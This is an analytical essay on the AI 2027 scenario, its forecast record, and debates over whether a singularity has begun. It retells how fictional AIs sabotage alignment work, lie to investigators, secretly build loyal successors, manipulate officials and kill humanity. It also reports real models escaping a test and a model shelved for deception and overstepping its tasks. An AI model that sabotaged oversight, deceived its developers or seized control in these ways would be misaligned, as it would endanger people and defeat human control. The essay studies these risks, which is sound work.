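*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion through a scenario with companies, governments and calendar dates, which growth models leave out. The scenario starts in mid-2025 and has two endings. In one of them, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-authors include the blogger Scott Alexander and the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland.

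Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts before they had one they found plausible. They finished the deadly ending first, then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

### The agents and their multipliers

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The most important rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research, because it expects the company that automates its own research to move fastest.

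Kokotajlo and colleagues use a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but leaves out gains from using more computing power.

| Date in the story | Leading system | Multiplier | Human researchers at OpenBrain |
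|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Automate routine parts of their jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each manage a team of AI systems |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Manage AI coders and choose what to study |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Mostly unable to contribute since June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Can barely follow the work |

The multipliers are small compared with the workforce behind them. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working 30 times faster. This labour only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing for the other half, so overall progress only roughly doubles. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as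 people, but a shortage of computing for experiments limits the multiplier on algorithmic progress to 50.

A high multiplier is compatible with a ceiling on progress. If the cost of training a given model has been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching diminishing returns and hard limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this example, so they accept the kind of limit that Thorstad describes. Their scenario only requires the limit to be well above human ability.

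The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* contains the growth model behind the story and sets out milestones from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher and beyond. The group acknowledges that the forecast relies on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### Where misalignment enters

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenBrain's leaders spend the rest of the year afraid of losing their lead. The plot up to September depends only on the growth forecast and some guesses about politics and espionage.

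AI 2027 separately assumes that Agent-4 is misaligned. Like every system before it, Agent-4 has failed to absorb the goals and rules its developers wrote down. The scenario attributes this to training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 therefore wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the rules as an annoying constraint. Self-improvement doesn't cause the misalignment in the scenario, but it makes the misaligned system better at AI research than any human.

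OpenBrain catches Agent-4 when the company's older AI systems notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, which suggests it has been sabotaging them. "AI 2027" considers it very plausible that nobody would notice the sabotage. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

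In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. December 2027 is probably the last month people have a plausible chance of keeping control. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a false peace and create a successor, Consensus-1, that serves them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

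In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way because two people switch sides. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but has a multiplier of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. OpenBrain uses a new training method to develop an aligned successor by January 2028, and superintelligence arrives that April. People become rich and mostly content, but a very small group controls the AI.

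The scenario therefore includes all three specific dangers discussed earlier, which depend on different assumptions. The killing in 2030 is a loss of control that requires both misalignment and a system able to outwit governments. The slowdown ending has power concentration without misalignment, and some committee members fantasise about taking over the world. Misuse appears in July 2027, when outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on biological weapons data, and it then gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions. This danger requires no misalignment, and the model is still far from superintelligence.

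### If progress is slower

During 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this pace roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

A slower pace would weaken the pressure behind the committee's vote. A two-month lead is worth more than eight years of algorithmic progress at the unaided human pace with a multiplier of 50, but only six months with a multiplier of 3. Leaders would find it easier to pause for two months if they lost only six months of progress. They would also have more time to investigate suspicious results and bring in outside experts.

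Slower progress wouldn't fix the training problem. If developers keep rewarding answers that only look honest, they could still hand power to a misaligned system over ten years instead of one. Even in the scenario, Agent-5 prefers reliability to speed, and the killing comes more than two years after people lose their last good chance to stop it.

The scenario's catastrophe therefore depends much more on how capable AI eventually becomes than on whether that happens in 2027. It could still follow a slow takeoff. But if progress levelled off at Agent-3, people would have a dishonest and very capable coder, and no system able to take over a government in the way the scenario describes.

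### What a plot adds

A growth model assumes that research continues, and Chalmers set aside events that could stop progress, such as a ban or a war. AI 2027 gives reasons why no such event occurs, including a stolen AI model and a President who doesn't want to stop while America is winning. These reasons may be wrong, but critics can argue with them. The dates and numbers also let readers check the early part of the story against what happens.

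Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even when that hypothesis is unlikely.

The date in the title is easy to mistake for a median forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, and suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The AI Futures Project's accompanying *Timelines Forecast* included three forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder, centred on 2028, 2030 and 2033, with ranges running from 2026 or 2027 to 2040 or beyond 2050. In the group's models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but the median was later.

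The scenario reached policy circles quickly. Twelve days after it came out, the legal and security publication Lawfare released an interview titled *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Its introduction mentioned the "lot of attention" the work had already received. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. This is evidence of access to policymakers, but not of how many of them believed the scenario.

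### AI as normal technology

In public debate, the usual opponents of the scenario are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

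In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. However fast laboratories improve their methods, the world changes only as people use the results, and people do this slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, for predicting sepsis, had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

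The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that hospitals buying official software are among the most cautious. Doctors had already bypassed their institutions, with 76 per cent in one study using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group also argued that its scenario requires early adoption only by AI companies, the government and the armed forces, and AI companies need no regulator's approval to use their own newest models.

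This reply is convincing about AI research but less so about the rest of the plot. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can ignore the answer, but the generals in the race ending let AI systems act without human approval. The group also admits that industry presents more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, yet in the race ending the two countries are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the fourth step in the chain of claims, that the world changes quickly. It gives less reason to rule out a disaster that begins inside a few institutions.

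The two sides also disagree about whether there are speed limits on learning. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, because engineers can't let a car crash millions of times to learn. They expect similar limits wherever knowledge requires experiments on people. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and sees no reason why AI couldn't eventually learn from as little data as a person does, or less. The possibility of such systems means the speed limit isn't fixed, but it isn't evidence that they will arrive soon.

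Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, Agent-5 would lose much of its power, since it rises by advising and manipulating officials. The AI Futures Project answers that exceptionally gifted people keep surpassing earlier records, so it would be odd for the limit to be the current human best, which it treats as an accident of evolution. But even an AI system only as persuasive as the best human could be dangerous if millions of people talked to it every day.

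Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with the AI Futures Project over safety measures. They favour auditing, monitoring and ordinary security, which don't require anyone to trust an AI system's goals. The AI Futures Project thinks these measures are valuable while AI is close to human level, and the humans in its slowdown ending rely on them. But it expects the measures to fail against a much more intelligent adversary. Much of the disagreement about control therefore comes from disagreement about whether superintelligence will arrive.

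### El Louadi's missing evidence

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis objects more directly to the growth forecast. He argues that sixty years after Good, nobody had observed a single case of sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. Experiments designed to produce it had made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers, he adds, had conceived every major architectural advance since 2023.

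Some of his supporting evidence is weak. One graph shows AI improving smoothly with no sign of takeoff, but El Louadi calculated the line from growth in computing power and a standard scaling law, so it would be smooth even if AI had begun to speed up research. He also notes that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Rising costs don't rule out an explosion either, as Eth and Davidson showed with their model.

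In autumn 2026, after El Louadi wrote, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is even roughly right, AI is speeding up its own development, and his classification of recursive self-improvement as unobserved is out of date.

El Louadi's stricter claim may still hold, because AI companies employ human researchers and no system has been shown to run the whole process by itself. But he also argued that the long absence of evidence should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe, and by the same reasoning, evidence of acceleration should make them less sceptical.

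El Louadi also calls the existential-risk story an ideological distraction from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. The story could distract people and still be true. The complaint also fits *AI 2027* poorly, because the scenario treats control by a small group of executives and officials as a danger even when the AI is aligned. According to El Louadi, *AI 2027* asserts that AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete, but it has two endings and says that much of it is guesswork.

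### The forecast record

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* first moved later and then sharply earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the median for full coding automation about three to five years later than before, mainly because it better modeled how automation speeds up research. The change was therefore largely a correction of the project's own method.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's predicted pace on quantitative measures. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted. They had also expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best system reached 74.5 per cent.

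The overall grade depends on how they average the results. Averaging over categories gave 58 to 66 per cent, while individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. One of their published graphs also contained an error, which affects the comparison for coding tasks. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line in that graph.

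At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Their own record at that point suggested the scenario was too fast, though not wildly so.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and adopted a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method projects that the gain above normal speed will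 keep doubling, so a speed-up of 1.5 times would become 2 times and then 3 times.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to infer that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

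Several simple extrapolations support the new date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of its existing model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. This last result deserves less weight because even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November. The filter therefore keeps a small and extreme set of runs from a model that had just failed, and the group couldn't reach strong conclusions about why.

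Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, while many others remain sceptical. Nearly all of the change in the AI Futures Project's forecast since August is based on new evidence about acceleration. METR's report is the largest single source of that evidence, so a serious error in it would undo much of the change.

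The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) makes a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores eighteen months of forecasts. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September that year. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

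Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. That range comes from the AI Futures Project's own August update, so it isn't independent confirmation. The scenario's revenue forecast is easier to check, since it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The claim that almost everyone expected too little progress fits 2026 better than 2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. Forecasters underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 points, but were fairly close on most of the other tests. Todd also agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor.

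This record is much weaker evidence about how the story ends. The two endings share every prediction up to the committee's vote in October 2027, so even perfect accuracy until then would not make one more likely than the other. The graded quantitative predictions concern things like test scores, revenue and computing. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending existing trends for their forecasts through 2026, and warned that events would become much less predictable after that.

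Accurate trend forecasts make it harder to dismiss the catastrophe on the ground that such capable systems are many decades away. But the ending also depends on whether training produces AI that hides its goals, and on whether its developers notice and stop. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs about three months and hundreds of extra researchers to build an aligned system, and nobody can tell from test scores or revenue whether that would be enough.

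## Company leaders who say the singularity has begun

Kokotajlo and colleagues set their takeoff in 2027, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." During 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used similar language, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a different word. These leaders were asserting different steps of the chain.

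### What each leader claimed

Altman's essay is mostly about the first two steps. He argued that people were already using AI to do AI research faster, and that fitting a decade's research into a year or a month would obviously change the rate of progress. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it wasn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without help. He also described two loops outside the laboratory. Income from AI was paying for more data centres, and robots might one day run the whole supply chain that makes robots and chip factories. But he didn't estimate whether any of these loops gets faster from one round to the next, which determines whether progress explodes or fizzles out in Eth and Davidson's model.

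Altman rejected the fifth step, expecting that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". Progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This describes an exponential curve fairly well, but an exponential curve has no event horizon, just as Kurzweil's had no real "knee". The curve gives no reason to place one in 2025 rather than 2015, and Altman didn't name anything that people could no longer undo.

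By July 2026 Sam Altman was more emphatic, saying on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Altman also called the change "awesome for the world" and described the visions of some rival companies as "quite terrifying". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out the problem that if a singularity can start while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, any new capability can count as another sign of it.

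Musk has used the word more loosely. LaPresse (2026) reported that he said "we have entered the technological singularity" in January 2026, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Weeks later he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). In November he applied the word to a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software and announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Those posts appear in *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), an item from the news site The Ticker that a user copied to the forum Free Republic.

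Safer driving software could at most be a sign of the fourth step, that the world is changing quickly, not of the third, superintelligence. On the fifth step, Musk doubts that humans will still be in control in ten years, according to a user's summary of his July interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). So even by his own account, people haven't yet lost control, although he says the singularity has begun.

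Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that his team had debated whether to end that way, and that to him the word "means the era that we're in". That definition doesn't quite match the image of foothills, which suggests the singularity is still ahead. His evidence was that AI agents and coding tools were starting to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

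The rest of his case was a forecast. Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, could arrive within four years. At an event described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. That claim concerns the fourth step. He expected people to recognise the foothills only when they looked back in ten years.

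Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential" to "singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. His company, Anthropic, makes the clearest claim about the mechanism behind the singularity. It says that its model Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. This is the first step of the chain, and outsiders could check it with the right data.

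Humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing, as Axios noted in August 2026, so none of this amounts to a closed loop.

### Riemer and Peter's objection

Riemer and Peter (2026), two University of Sydney professors, argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that today's systems have neither of the features the singularity requires. Drawing on Vinge, they say a system must repeatedly improve itself and exceed human intelligence.

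On the first point, they point out that a language model's weights are fixed by the time anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. Making a smarter model takes another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. They accept that AI generates training data, tunes prompts and writes code for the software around a model, but all of this happens inside a process that humans start.

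This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a program editing its own mind, but Good's argument doesn't depend on such a program. He described a machine that designs a better machine, and the first machine can stay unchanged. The important question is how much of the design work still needs people, and Riemer and Peter don't try to measure that. Their point about training runs does support Ord's view that generation times can't shrink towards zero, which rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth.

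Bostrom takes a position between theirs and Altman's. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks AI still lacks the ability to keep learning. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Riemer and Peter's second objection is that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. AI is far better than people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This counts against Musk's claim of "unequivocal" superintelligence, since a system that fails at a child's tasks doesn't beat the best humans at virtually everything. The objection is much weaker against the first two steps, because an AI system that can't tie a shoelace could still speed up AI research,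 and the feedback loop only requires it to be good at research.

They also argue that the story helps OpenAI, because talk of an agent "going rogue" blames the technology for a gross failure of security governance. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus calls Altman's 2025 essay self-contradictory and says it never defines "singularity". He also thinks people could still switch the systems off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. If he is right, the world hasn't passed a technical point of no return, though greed can be hard to overcome.

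### An explosion of many minds

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) offers a rival account. It accepts the idea of an intelligence explosion but argues that the usual picture, in which a single mind improves itself to godlike intelligence, is almost certainly wrong. Writing in *Science*, Evans and colleagues expect the growth of intelligence to be plural and social, more like that of a city.

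They support this partly with history, arguing that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

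Their other evidence comes from AI models that write out their reasoning before answering. In an earlier study of models including DeepSeek-R1, they found that the reasoning often reads like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. Strengthening this conversational pattern made the models more accurate on hard problems. The pattern also grew without direct training when developers rewarded models only for correct answers.

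The study supports the view that argument helps reasoning. It is weaker evidence that power will be spread among many systems, because a single model produces the whole debate. The historical examples, language and writing, transformed human life over thousands of years, but they do not show whether the next jump will take decades or months.

The biggest difference is over what to do. Evans and colleagues compare the standard way of training AI on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt it can work for billions of agents. They want "institutional alignment", in which agents fill defined roles with rules and checks, as judges and juries do in a courtroom. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. They warn that belief in a single supermind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist".

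But many minds won't necessarily check one another. In AI 2027, the danger comes from a society of machines, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that work together and share a goal. Evans and colleagues note that no individual member can fully control a company or a state. A social explosion could therefore still fulfil the fifth step of the chain, unless the institutions they propose are in place in time and the agents don't collude.

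All three work on a research team at Google, which would benefit if governments gave up trying to prevent superintelligence. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but the weaknesses above do not depend on who employs them.

### Who benefits from the story

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, thinks the story is mainly a way of gaining power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he argues that company leaders who warn about superintelligence while building it make themselves look indispensable. Investors may stop asking about ordinary profits if they believe a company is making humanity's last invention. He cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI as an example.

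He also describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which executives speak of AGI as if it were a force of nature. He argues that this draws money and researchers towards AGI while other kinds of AI lose support, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. Meanwhile, he says, the public gives too little attention to warehouse workers already managed by algorithms and to content moderators who suffer trauma from filtering violent material.

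Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies' strategy with the tobacco industry's. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies instead draw attention to enormous future harms, which makes present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them kept to it.

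Musk's record fits this charge best. Electrek (2026) points out that he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026, and that he made new claims about it while Tesla's sales were falling for a second year. He has used the same word in promoting a funding round and a car.

Altman's case is harder for the critics to explain. Kayser-Bril describes an industry that spreads fear, but Altman has been promising that the singularity will be gentle. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is likely to go badly by default, accused Altman of trying to convince readers of his essay that everything would be fine. If alarm and reassurance both count as proof of the same commercial strategy, it is hard to see what a leader could say that would count against it.

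O'Sullivan's account of timing also needs revising. He observed that AGI always seems to be five to twenty years off, which is soon enough to attract money but postpones accountability. Leaders who say the singularity has already begun can be held accountable now, at least if they define the word clearly enough for someone to check. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips behind the boom, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week, so companies evidently don't need the story to make money from AI.

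Researchers have run experiments to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. It is easier to show that a story would be useful to a company than to show that it has the intended effect.

### What the companies gave up

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than speeches. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. That month OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later said came "at a real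 competitive cost".

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is hard to reconcile with O'Sullivan's description of safety work as "elaborate safety theatre", and it contrasts with the 2023 moratorium, which nobody observed. But OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company might also hold back a deceptive model for ordinary commercial reasons, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the Hugging Face break-in had already embarrassed OpenAI. The decision shows that safety tests can delay a product, but it isn't evidence that the singularity has begun, because a model can deceive people without being superintelligent.

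OpenAI went further in November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had called for industry-wide limits on AI development. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and show that their safeguards work before each increase. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

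That is a change from *The Gentle Singularity*, where Altman planned to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He and Brockman now argued that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Vinge's worry about a mind far beyond its keepers, but they think companies can decide not to build it, which contradicts the idea that superintelligence is inevitable.

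Pachocki suggests using perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and is measured before the later stages of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely word fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and that models began to solve open mathematics problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to about 2.1, so a small change in perplexity can accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

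On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied with his company's own loss figures. He objected that each company measures its models on its own code, so the scores can't be compared. He also argued that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs, which he thought "may be a more dangerous path". As an example, he said such a limit would treat two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals because both have a loss of about 0.904, although they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

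Kaplan's post discussed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, a check that The Rupture Brief found in neither of OpenAI's essays. The critics' charge is strongest where that check is missing. A limit that companies write for themselves and measure on private data would leave them as the guardians O'Sullivan describes, and they give up nothing until somebody enforces it. A company that calls for a ceiling also advertises that it expects to reach it. Still, Kaplan's objections were about the measure, and Anthropic offered to collaborate.

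### Motive and truth

A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that AI has begun to speed up its own development substantially. If a disinterested expert would announce this 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false, the announcement should raise the estimate to about 69 per cent. A chief executive with shares to sell might announce it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false, which raises the estimate only to about 22 per cent. The announcement does not make the claim less likely in either case. Proof of a commercial motive therefore moves the estimate back towards its starting point, and any further judgement of the claim requires other evidence.

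In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the newsletter Faster, Please! called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still treated his essay as a serious attempt both to inform and to persuade.

Readers can check some of what Altman wrote without trusting him. In June 2025 he predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI said that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That was the company's own account, but mathematicians can check any proofs it publishes. Altman also wrote that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He had much the same commercial interest in both predictions, and the second could still prove wrong.

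## Why the story attracts attention: charisma and the experiments on distraction

Critics such as O'Sullivan and Kayser-Bril think that talk of superintelligence takes attention away from harms AI already causes. They are right only if the story attracts attention and leaves less of it for those harms. Campaigners care more about whether people who hear the story then act. Researchers have studied all three questions, with different results.

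### Charisma without a person

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, explain the story's attraction with the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma. Weber used the word for a quality that sets some people apart, so that others treat them as having supernatural or at least exceptional powers. Agar and Vilaça extend it from people to events. Their main example is Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

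They think superintelligence now has a similar aura. A chess novice can hope to learn how a grandmaster won, but nobody can hope to follow a mind defined as beyond human comprehension. They argue that this leaves people unable to respond rationally. On their account, the story is attractive partly because of the last step of the singularity claim, that people can't foresee or steer the result.

Conservationists know that charisma affects public concern. People care much more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. To separate charisma from evidence, Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes that might change how much people worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else. If scientists found that a warming climate was helping a parasitic fungus to infect mice, that would be an intrinsic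 cause for worry about a fungal pandemic. The television series *The Last of Us*, which is about such a pandemic, is only an extrinsic cause.

Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence. They conjecture that films account for some of the remaining worry, because simple stories spread easily and shape decisions. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that vivid books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

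The weak point is the conclusion that people tend to worry about superintelligence too much. Agar and Vilaça say they don't assess how likely it is or how soon it might come, and without such an estimate nobody can tell whether the current level of worry is too high or too low. They also concede that a charismatic film can bring worry closer to the right level without offering any evidence, as *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done for climate change.

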